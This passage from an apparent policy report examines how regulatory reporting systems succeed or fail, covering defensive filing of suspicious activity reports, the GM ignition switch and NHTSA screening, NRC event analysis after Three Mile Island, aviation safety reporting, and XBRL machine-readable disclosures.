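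| Fiscal year | SARs | CTRs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

These are FinCEN's own totals. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower figure of 4.1 million SARs for the calendar year, presumably because it leaves out some filings. Banks and credit unions filed just over half of those 4.1 million.

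### How a fine can make reports useless

In 2005, FinCEN warned that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the transactions were suspicious. Takáts built a model to explain this practice, called defensive reporting.

In the model, a bank pays to check a transaction and receives a high or low signal. Laundering usually produces a high signal and legal transactions a low one. The bank then decides whether to pay to file a report. It cannot convey in the report how strongly it suspects laundering, so the government knows only whether the bank filed one. The government investigates reported transactions more often than unreported ones. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

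The bank therefore files a report when its expected fine for silence is greater than the cost of reporting:

probability of laundering, given the signal × probability that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose a bank checks 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 90 percent of the time. (Real laundering is presumably much rarer, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.)

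| | Laundering | Legal | Total | Chance of laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High signal | 90 | 90 | 180 | 1 in 2 |
| Low signal | 10 | 810 | 820 | 1 in 82 |

Suppose also that a report costs $100 and that the government uncovers 1 percent of unreported laundering. If the fine is $500,000, not reporting a high-signal transaction costs the bank $2,500 on average (1/2 × 1% × $500,000). Not reporting a low-signal one costs about $61, less than the $100 cost of a report. The bank therefore reports only the 180 high-signal transactions.

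If the fine rises to $1 million, the expected cost of not reporting a low-signal transaction rises to about $122. Reporting is then cheaper for low-signal transactions too, so the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. The switch happens at a fine of $820,000.

When a bank reports every transaction, the government can no longer tell which ones the bank found suspicious. In the model, the government investigates each transaction in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. If the bank reports selectively, the government might uncover the truth about 41 percent of the reported transactions and 1 percent of the others. That is 82 out of 1,000 transactions, of which 37 are laundering. If the bank reports all 1,000, the government has to treat them alike. At the corresponding rate of 8.2 percent, it again uncovers the truth about 82, but only about 8 are laundering.

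Very low fines also fail, because they give the bank no incentive to check transactions. If each check costs $9, the fine in this example must be at least $30,000 to make checking worthwhile.

The upper limit, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything, can also change. It falls from $820,000 to $410,000 if software halves the cost of a report or if the government uncovers twice as much unreported laundering. Takáts therefore reaches the odd conclusion that a government that investigates more because it takes laundering more seriously should lower its fines. The United States raised its fines after the attacks of September 2001.

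### How well the model fits

Unlike banks in the model's extreme case, American banks do not report every transaction. Their SARs also contain a written account of what happened, which may help a reader tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. A milder version of the model is more plausible, in which heavy fines lead banks to report weaker suspicions and the base rate falls, as in the earlier example of 10,000 reports.

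Takáts found that banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of how much money was laundered were roughly stable. The figures fit the model, but they are national totals for a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

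Better data from Italy are more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit, but it shows that a rise in filings is not enough to prove that banks are reporting defensively.

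### Lower fines or a fee per report

Takáts's simplest remedy is a lower fine. Supervisors could also promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines.

Another remedy is to charge the bank a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee doubles the cost of a report to $200. A bank facing a $1 million fine would then still report high-signal transactions but not low-signal ones, because staying silent about a low-signal transaction costs only $122. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, since their purpose is to make each bank think before it files.

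The fee seems safer than a lower fine, which would weaken the deterrent against dishonest banks. Takáts models banks as honest informants, but acknowledges that the owners of small money-transfer businesses may have stronger incentives than bank managers to ignore suspicious transactions. A fee leaves the fine in place, but the fee would have to be small enough that banks still report real suspicions that might prove wrong.

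FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal 2025, up from $35 million in 2004. Automation has made reports easier to produce, and some bank representatives say it has increased the number of currency transaction reports.

### How many reports investigators open

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) measured how many currency transaction reports (CTRs) law enforcement agencies accessed. Businesses filed about 167 million CTRs from fiscal 2014 through 2023, and agencies accessed 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's online portal. Some agencies also search copies of the database on their own systems. In 2023, agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports through the portal and these systems combined.

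Access records are an imperfect measure of how many reports investigators read. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read a report's main details in a list of search results without opening it. In 2023, agencies accessed 52 percent of the currency transaction reports (CTRs) that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3 percent of all CTRs. A report with more names matches more searches, but some officials told GAO that reports with many names were hard to interpret and likely to produce false matches.

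The evidence on SARs is less direct. In an investigation by BuzzFeed News and its partners that drew on a large leak of SARs, sources said that nobody reads most of them. FinCEN reports that about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025 named people under investigation in five FBI programmes. That is equivalent to 0.4 percent of the year's SARs, though many other agencies also use them.

Surveys of investigators are much more favourable. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database, and 60 percent responded. GAO estimated that 91 percent of agencies considered CTRs important to investigations or prosecutions, and that 67 percent used them at least occasionally to identify the need for a new investigation. But 64 percent could have used SARs instead with similar efficiency. In FinCEN's own survey of about 1,400 users, 86 percent said the data had helped to open a new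 investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that its low response rates may limit the usefulness of these results, and GAO had found earlier versions of the survey unreliable.

Only about 13 percent of agencies track their use of currency transaction reports (CTRs), so few have records that could settle the matter. The criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) are an exception. From fiscal 2020 to 2022, about 35 of their cases a year began with a CTR, or roughly one for every 600,000 CTRs filed. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) lead to more cases. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent of the investigators' new cases began with a report from the database, and 89 percent of those began with a SAR.

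FinCEN also points out that the main suspect appeared in at least one report in 88.6 percent of new IRS cases. This is weaker evidence that the reports are useful, because a suspect who handled large amounts of cash would probably have appeared in the database anyway.

### The value of a report that nobody has opened

Investigators mostly use currency transaction reports (CTRs) as an archive, which is the best argument for keeping reports that nobody has read. A search for a suspect's name may turn up a bank account they did not know about, in a report that looked unremarkable when the bank filed it years earlier. About 47 percent of agencies search CTRs as a standard step in every investigation. In fiscal 2025, agencies ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's database, which also holds other kinds of reports.

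Reports of legitimate transactions also waste less time when officials store the reports and search them by name than when they read every one, because a search skips most irrelevant records.

GAO's figures only partly support the argument. Agencies had accessed 5.7 percent of CTRs through the portal within three years of filing and 6.6 percent within five. They continued to open older reports, but after nine years they had accessed only 7.6 percent of those from 2014, the oldest group.

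The archive could still be worth its cost. FinCEN's figures imply that a CTR costs a business about $3.40 to file, or about $63 for each one that an agency opened in the portal. Some banks estimate $10 to $81 per report, or about $185 to $1,500 for each one opened. Even $1,500 might be reasonable for a decisive piece of evidence, but many opened reports will contain nothing useful. These figures also don't include the loss of privacy for the people in the database, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

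Currency transaction reports (CTRs) can help catch criminals even if nobody reads them. Officials told GAO that criminals go to some trouble to avoid the reports, for example by structuring deposits (splitting them to stay under the reporting threshold), and that this makes the criminals easier to catch in other ways. Businesses reported structuring more than 900,000 times a year between fiscal 2019 and 2023.

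The argument for keeping reports as an archive is weaker for suspicious activity reports (SARs). A bank files a SAR partly to prompt an investigation, and if it describes a fraud in progress, finding the report three years later will not help the victims much.

### Higher thresholds in the United States

GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused currency transaction reports, for example by raising the reporting threshold, and FinCEN agreed. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut filings by 65 percent in fiscal 2023. Adjusting the original $10,000 threshold for inflation, to about $73,000, would have cut them by at least 90 percent. But an estimated 76 percent of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime.

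Bills in both houses of Congress would raise the threshold for currency transaction reports to $30,000 and the minimums for suspicious activity reports to $3,000 and $10,000. The Senate version dates from October 2025, and the House version was in committee in January 2026 (BillTrack50, 2025). FinCEN's own overhaul of the rules was still a proposal in October 2026, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. In November, FinCEN withdrew an older plan to collect identifying information on many more cross-border transactions (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

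Raising the threshold for currency transaction reports would reduce filings, because the amount of cash determines whether a bank must file. Raising the minimums for suspicious activity reports would remove some small cases, but would not by itself change a bank's incentive to report defensively above the new minimum.

### Personal-data breaches in the European Union

Companies in the European Union face similar incentives when they lose control of personal data, for example when hackers steal customer records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A company often cannot rule out a risk after three days, and authorities can fine it for failing to notify, so notifying is the cautious choice.

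In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notices only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. Companies would have 96 hours to file them on a common EU template, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* notes that data protection authorities supported the higher threshold and longer deadline in a joint opinion in February 2026, but opposed the Commission's plan to change the definition of personal data. Regulators seldom volunteer to receive less information, so their support suggests that many current notices are of little use to them, though it does not show how many.

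In Takáts's terms, a higher threshold works much like a lower fine, because it makes a penalty for not reporting less likely. It may not help much with borderline cases, since a company that cannot tell a high risk from an ordinary one still has reason to notify. A higher threshold could also hide patterns. A series of small data breaches could point to a serious flaw, perhaps in widely used software, like the reports of crumbling foam in Philips breathing machines. A threshold for AI incidents involves the same trade-off between receiving fewer reports and missing patterns.

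The extra day will probably matter less. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expects it to make very little difference to most companies, because they need longer than that to gather the details and their first notices will still be very general.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now settle the final text with the European Parliament. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported in November that no obligation had changed yet, so companies still have 72 hours.

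## Incident reports in vehicle, nuclear and aviation safety

Old reports help only if someone knows what to look for in them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began receiving reports about a faulty ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars in 2003. By the time GM recalled the cars in February 2014, NHTSA's staff had not connected the switch with the air bags that were failing to inflate in the same models.

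### The General Motors ignition switch

The GM ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, for example if the driver's knee knocked the keys. The engine then cut out, and the car lost its power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

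According to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at NHTSA's parent department, the Department of Transportation (DOT), NHTSA received 9,266 consumer complaints about the recalled models between 2003 and the recall. GM also sent it about 15,600 field reports, which describe faults raised by customers or repair shops, and about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. These totals cover faults of every kind, so only some concerned the ignition switch, but a few described its fault exactly. In June 2005 a Chevrolet Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of a letter to GM, which said that the slightest touch on the ignition could shut the car off and that this obviously called for a recall.

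One employee was the first to read every consumer complaint. Nearly 78,000 arrived in 2014, or about 330 each working day, and he spent roughly half his time on other duties. In an eight-hour day, that left him less than 45 seconds per complaint. He forwarded about 10 percent to eight advanced screeners, who would have received about four each a day. The other 90 percent may not have had a second reader. The advanced screeners also did engineering work that belonged to the investigators. For example, one froze a brake part to see how ice affected it.

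The auditors could trace individual decisions only from 2013, when NHTSA began requiring screeners to write down their reasons. From then until the recall, the agency received 926 complaints about the affected models. The first screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3 percent. Eleven of the 27 alleged that the front air bags had not inflated. The advanced screeners pursued none of the 11, noting either a minimal hazard or no trend they could act on.

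Haste does not explain why two NHTSA employees failed to record the link between the Cobalt's ignition switch and its air bags in 2007, after reading a report that described it. The report, which GM passed to NHTSA that June, came from a Wisconsin state trooper who had investigated a fatal Cobalt crash and concluded that the switch had probably slipped and stopped the air bags from inflating. The trooper had also found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching off while being driven. One of the two employees, an air bag investigator, noticed the position of the switch but blamed the air bags' failure on the long delay between the car's first and last impacts. NHTSA's own crash investigators had also suggested in April that the switch might be responsible. They said they had sent their report to the defects office, where nobody reviewed it.

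The trooper and the NHTSA staff had much the same facts, but the staff did not understand when the air bags in these cars should inflate. Three screeners who handled air bag incidents had no training in air bags, and NHTSA had originally hired one of them to review child seats. Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts this kind of failure.

GM and NHTSA also filed related reports under different categories. NHTSA gave manufacturers 24 codes for vehicles that may have over 15,000 components. GM filed one account of a knee hitting the keys under "engine and engine cooling", another under "electrical", and a service bulletin about the problem under "steering". NHTSA's contractors recorded one complaint as a headlight switch fault. A search for air bag reports would have missed all four.

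In November 2007 an NHTSA panel considered a proposal to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. The proposal cited 29 crashes and four deaths. An investigator argued against it because the two models drew air bag complaints at about the same rate as similar cars. The comparison was sensible, but an ordinary rate of air bag failures can still include failures with a new and fixable cause. The panel declined the proposal without recording why. It asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the screener assigned to do so left in 2008 and was not replaced. In 2011, an analysis of 22 models with possible air bag problems ranked the Cobalt second for injuries and fourth for deaths but only 15th for consumer complaints, the source screeners relied on most.

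In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. Before the recall, staff read only one of the 13 later field reports that may have concerned the switch, and they did not notice the software problem until afterwards.

GM deserves much of the blame. In a September 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company forfeited $900 million and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA. But the trooper identified the likely cause without that disclosure, so NHTSA could have too.

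### Later audits of the vehicle regulator

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations but found them harder to carry out. In a follow-up to an earlier audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan for its investigators but had not put it into practice.

The next full audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), suggests screening had improved. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and identified 32,482 of them, or 43 percent, as needing further substantive review. That is far more than the 10 percent the lone screener used to forward, although the two audits may have counted differently.

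The delays now occurred during investigations. The office aimed to finish a preliminary evaluation in 120 days, but those in the auditors' sample from 2018 and 2019 had been open for an average of 617 days. Of all 27 investigations in that sample, 26 missed their targets, as did seven of the eight from 2021. Staff blamed heavy correspondence, slow replies from manufacturers, and the time managers spent wording rejections of public petitions tactfully. Records were still in several unconnected systems, and 41 percent of the records of potential defects lacked a priority score, including some about alleged fires and fuel leaks.

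The NHTSA divisions that handle defects and recalls grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of new preliminary and engineering investigations stayed at a little over 20 a year. That number is an imperfect measure of output, because manufacturers often start a recall as soon as NHTSA begins asking questions. The workload has not eased since. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* show about 76,300 complaints in the year to March 2026, and Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had lost staff through firings, buyouts and layoffs.

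### The crash-reporting order for automated vehicles

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has also required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers fully automated driving systems and the more common driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025.

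| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or trip to hospital | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within one day if involved | Report within five days if struck |
| Car towed away, but nothing more serious | Report within five days | Report within five days for automated driving; no report for driver assistance |
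| Minor crash with automated driving | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports it | One reports it, unless another has different facts |
| No crashes that month | Report saying so | No report |

NHTSA explained in its 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often did not follow up on a report for several days, so they gained little from having it the next morning, and that companies usually called about the most noteworthy crashes anyway. Duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes confused staff, who could not immediately tell that they already knew about the crash. NHTSA now expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours on them,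 down from 31,319, though some of that reduction comes from better estimates and companies' growing experience.

The regulator loses almost nothing by removing duplicate and empty reports, but the new gap in reporting driver-assistance crashes is harder to defend. When a car using driver assistance hits a wall and needs a tow truck, the company must report the crash if an air bag inflates, but not if the air bags fail and nobody is hurt. The GM defect caused this kind of air bag failure, and the cases without injuries are useful early warnings.

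The order also does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges, so analysts cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports. The FDA has the same difficulty with medical devices. Companies whose cars transmit data automatically also learn of more crashes, and may look more dangerous than competitors that wait for customers to call. NHTSA received 14 comments in 2026, most in favour of keeping the order, and left it unchanged.

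### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

Almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open there and the operators made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. The plant's owner, the manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) all analysed the event. According to the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote memos urging the company to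 tell operators not to shut off emergency cooling too early. The memos stalled inside the company, which did not send out the instructions until after the accident.

The NRC did no better, by its own account. Callan (1998) reports in *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities* that the agency's analysis of Davis-Besse was not comprehensive, that it had no effective system for passing the lessons to other plants, and that it had not heard of a similar event at a Swiss reactor in 1974.

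Before 1979 the NRC was receiving more reports than it could evaluate. Reporting requirements differed from plant to plant and did not separate important events from trivial ones. An office for evaluating event reports had existed since 1972, but the NRC dismantled it in a 1975 reorganisation, when the agency was concentrating on approving and inspecting new plants. In 1978 Congress's auditors criticised the NRC for not analysing the reports systematically. In February 1979 the commissioners asked for a briefing on the subject, but the Three Mile Island accident happened before their staff could give it.

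### What the NRC built after 1979

In July 1979 the NRC's commissioners approved a new Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data (AEOD). Its staff were to look for patterns across all plants and recommend action to the rest of the agency. AEOD reported to the NRC's top manager instead of to the officials who licensed and inspected reactors. Those officials also had to keep their own analysts, because the commissioners had decided some duplication was necessary. AEOD's first director, the engineer Carlyle Michelson, had warned before the Three Mile Island accident that a small leak could mislead operators about the water level.

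The office also needed better reports. In 1983 the NRC adopted a rule, effective January 1984, that set common criteria for licensee event reports. A plant had to report within 30 days if, for example, a safety system activated, a serious fault weakened one of the barriers that contain radiation, or a single cause disabled several safety systems meant to be independent. Plants no longer had to report most failures of individual components to the NRC.

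The rule also requires each report to include a short abstract, the cause, the safety consequences, the corrective action and a narrative clear enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants but not that one. The plant must also mention any similar past events of its own. Filers therefore do some of the work of connecting reports, which NHTSA's 24 codes never required of them. But a plant cannot be expected to know about every event elsewhere, so the NRC still needed people to compare reports from different plants.

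Reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its staff study events, send the lessons to every plant and visit plants to check whether managers have applied them. Their evaluations are confidential, which encourages frankness but means the public has to trust the industry's judgement. INPO and its members also share a strong motive to prevent serious accidents, since another one at any plant would hurt them all.

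In 1998 the NRC's managers proposed to abolish AEOD. They argued that event reports, inspections and communication with plants had all improved, and that INPO was now doing credible work too. AEOD had also taken on incident response and technical training in 1987, so only about a third of its 88 headquarters positions still dealt mainly with operating experience. The plan moved most of the analysis to the research office. The office that regulates reactors would do the routine review of event reports, with three positions for that work and related rules. The agency expected to save about ten positions, partly by removing duplication. AEOD closed in January 1999 (NRC 1999).

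Three years later, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had corroded a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to review and follow up relevant operating experience, and the NRC then set up a new programme to do so. It is impossible to know whether AEOD would have prevented the damage, especially as the plant's owner had given the NRC misleading information. But this was the second time the agency had closed an office for reading event reports and later needed to replace it. Such an office is an easy target for budget cuts because nobody can observe the accidents it prevents.

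### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation has a reporting system with a similar origin. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

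The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives around 100,000 voluntary reports a year, mostly from pilots but also from controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

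Two analysts, typically retired pilots or controllers, screen each report when it arrives. If they see an urgent hazard, they send an alert, without names, to the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They combine reports about the same event and choose a minority for full analysis, which may include telephoning the reporter for more detail. They then remove identifying information and add the report to a public database. At 250 working days a year, 100,000 reports is about 400 a day, not much more than the 330 complaints a day that one NHTSA employee was reading in half his time.

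If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to ASRS within ten days, the FAA will normally waive any fine or suspension, though it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and pilots lose it if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years. Some pilots therefore file mainly to protect themselves, as banks do. This harms the reports less than it does in banking, because a pilot who has already decided to seek protection has little reason to leave out what went wrong. However, the mixed motives make the totals an unreliable measure of how often something happens.

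ASRS staff cannot order anyone to change a procedure or move a flight path. They depend on the FAA to act.

### Near misses at Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a route that ran directly beneath the approach to one of the runways. Journalists later searched the ASRS database and found earlier reports from airline pilots about close encounters with helicopters there.

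The FAA also had access to much more systematic data. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came close near the airport. In 85 cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, according to KBIA (2025). The airport handled 944,179 commercial flights in that period, counting take-offs and landings separately. That is one close encounter for every 62 flights, or about 13 a day, and one of the 85 closer ones every two weeks.

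NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal. Members of Congress apparently did not know about the near misses when they added ten daily flights at National Airport in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions* (2025).

Investigators said at a hearing that staff had reviewed near misses case by case (Gizmodo). Almost every near miss looks reassuring on its own, because the aircraft passed each other safely and a pilot or controller may have handled the situation well. The common cause was the position of the helicopter route, which becomes obvious only when someone plots many encounters on the same map. Reports of crumbling foam in Philips breathing machines misled the FDA in the same way.

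Failure to connect the reports was only part of the problem. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to a runway approach, for not regularly reviewing routes and available data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision, so some people had already recognised the danger.

The NTSB published its count of near misses, with urgent recommendations, less than six weeks after the collision. Its investigators had an easier task than the FAA, because they already knew which airport and which kinds of aircraft to examine, while the FAA oversees hundreds of airports and many kinds of conflict. But FAA rules called for an annual safety review of helicopter routes, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one at Reagan. An annual review would have given someone a reason to count the near misses along that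 route before the collision.

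## Machine-readable formats and the evidence from XBRL

NHTSA's staff struggled to find reports of GM's ignition fault partly because GM and the agency had filed them under several different codes, and later because the agency's software could not open GM's files. Regulators adopt machine-readable formats to avoid such problems. Each item in these formats carries a standard label, so software can extract it and compare it with the same item in other filings. Researchers know most about XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), the labelling standard that the SEC requires for companies' financial statements.

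### What a label does

Suppose a retailer's balance sheet contains the line "Inventories 412". A human reader finds the date and the words "in millions" at the top of the table, and the company's name on the cover. Software that extracts only the line misses this information. In XBRL, the company attaches the information to the figure.

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Concept | InventoryNet, the standard label for inventories |
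| Period | 31 December 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Company | The retailer's SEC identification number |
| Value | 412,000,000 |

An official can then search for every company whose inventories grew by more than 30 percent in a year while its sales fell, which may mean that it cannot sell its goods at the value in its accounts. Looking up the four figures needed for each company by hand in 7,400 annual reports, at five minutes a report, would take more than 600 hours. With labelled figures, the search takes a few seconds, and the official can spend the time on the companies it finds. But labelled figures can still be wrong, and someone still has to ask each company why its inventories grew.

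### Bank reports that must pass checks before filing

American bank regulators used XBRL on a large scale before the SEC did. In 2005, when about 8,200 banks were filing quarterly financial "call reports," the regulators moved the reports to a shared database that uses XBRL. *Improved Business Process Through XBRL* (2006), a paper by the FFIEC, the council that coordinates the bank regulators, compares the old and new systems.

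| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Data that passed logical checks on arrival | 66% | 95% |
| Data that passed arithmetic checks on arrival | 70% | 100% |
| Banks per analyst | 450–500 | 550–600 |
| Days after the quarter's end when analysts finished | 48 | 41 |

The gains came mainly from running the checks before banks submit their reports, not from abandoning paper, since banks had filed electronically since 1998. The regulators wrote their tests as formulas and gave them to the companies that make banks' reporting software. If a report fails, the software will not send it, according to American Banker's *FDIC Says XBRL-Only Format Is Good Fit for Call Reports*. A bank with an unusual but correct figure can attach an explanation, for example that it doubled its assets by buying another bank. Previously, an analyst had to phone and ask. Wagner wanted participants in rulemaking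 to filter their own material in much the same way.

The agencies that built the system published these figures in a paper recommending that others adopt XBRL, and there was no control group. The drop in errors is still convincing, because the software blocked faulty reports from being sent. The drop is weaker evidence for XBRL itself, since the regulators could have built the same checks into another format. It also doesn't show that supervision improved, and many banks whose reports added up correctly failed in the financial crisis a few years later.

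*The Value of Regulators as Monitors* provides better evidence that supervisors' attention matters. It studied banks after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its off-site surveillance, the monitoring it does without visiting. The affected banks manipulated their reported earnings more, and the ratio of their market value to book value fell by 7 percent. The study did not test labels, but it suggests that remote monitoring by supervisors constrains banks.

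### How the phased adoption helps to identify causes

According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016), the SEC introduced XBRL in 2009 for companies with at least $5 billion of shares in public hands, in 2010 for other large companies with more than $700 million, and in 2011 for the rest. At first, companies filed an ordinary report for human readers and a separate labelled copy for software. In 2018 the SEC adopted inline XBRL, which puts the labels inside the ordinary report so that the two versions cannot differ. This applied to the largest companies from June 2019 and the smallest from June 2021.

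Stages like these are useful to researchers because some companies have to change before others. Suppose that 3 percent of large companies received an SEC comment letter each quarter before they adopted the new format, and 4.5 percent did afterwards. The format might not have caused this rise of 1.5 percentage points, because the SEC might have been writing more letters to all companies. If the rate for smaller companies that had not yet adopted the format rose from 2 to 2.5 percent over the same period, the general increase was about half a point. Researchers subtract this from 1.5 and attribute the remaining 1 point to the format.

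This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the new format, both groups' rates would have risen by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together before the change, but they cannot rule out another event that affected only one group at the same time. The SEC phased in the format by company size, so anything else that happened to large companies in 2009 or 2019 could be mistaken for an effect of labels.

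### More comment letters after inline XBRL

The most direct test of whether labels help a regulator review filings is a master's thesis, *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?* (Xu, 2024). It compares large companies that had to adopt inline XBRL in June 2019 with smaller ones that did not yet have to, using 19,904 company-quarter observations from the year before the change and the year after. The SEC became more likely to send comment letters to the companies that had adopted the format, sent its first letter sooner after they filed, and raised more topics in its letters.

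The increase was larger in the SEC offices with the most companies to review, as one would expect if labels save staff time. It also seemed larger for companies whose financial year ends in December, when the SEC is busiest, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. The two groups had followed similar trends before June 2019. Xu found no effect when treating 2017 as the year of the change, or when comparing medium-sized companies with small ones, neither of which had to adopt the format in 2019.

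The size of the effect is less clear. Xu reports that the probability of a letter rose by 52 percent. The SEC sent letters in only about 2.5 percent of cases, so that increase would raise the rate to about 3.8 percent. But the coefficient in Xu's main model implies that the odds of a letter nearly tripled. The estimate also comes only from companies that received a letter in some quarters and not in others. There are at most about 500 such companies, because the whole sample has only about 500 instances of a company receiving a letter in a given quarter.

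A new audit rule may also explain the extra letters. For financial years ending on or after 30 June 2019, auditors of large companies had to describe the most difficult judgements in their audits, while auditors of smaller companies did not have to until December 2020. These descriptions may have given SEC staff new questions to ask about annual reports. The audit rule used the same $700 million threshold as inline XBRL, so even Xu's separate test around that threshold cannot separate the effects of the two rules. Some of the extra letters may also have been about faulty labels, which SEC staff do write to companies about, but this cannot explain the whole increase because the letters also raised more accounting topics.

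Even if Xu is right, labels did not offset whatever else was reducing the number of letters. Exchanges about periodic reports fell by nearly two-thirds between 2016 and 2021, the year the last companies moved to inline XBRL.

### Misreporting and tax avoidance

Labels might also deter companies from misreporting by making it easier to catch. *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* (2019) used the original three stages to study discretionary accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting estimates and is not explained by its ordinary business. Managers who want to exaggerate or smooth their profits often do so through these estimates. Discretionary accruals became significantly smaller after companies adopted XBRL. But they are measured as the accruals that a statistical model does not predict, so a large figure may reflect an unusual business instead of manipulation.

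The SEC's enforcement record is more concrete evidence, but there is much less of it. According to XBRL International, which maintains the standard, the SEC used labelled data over about four years in actions against six companies that had artificially met or beaten analysts' profit forecasts. It also used labelled data in a 2023 bribery case against a Colombian conglomerate. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2025) also reports charges against four companies in October 2024 over cybersecurity disclosures. The agency believes that these violations would have been much harder to detect and pursue without labelled data. That may be true, but there is no comparison with similar investigations that did not use it, and the cases involve only about a dozen of the thousands of companies the system covers.

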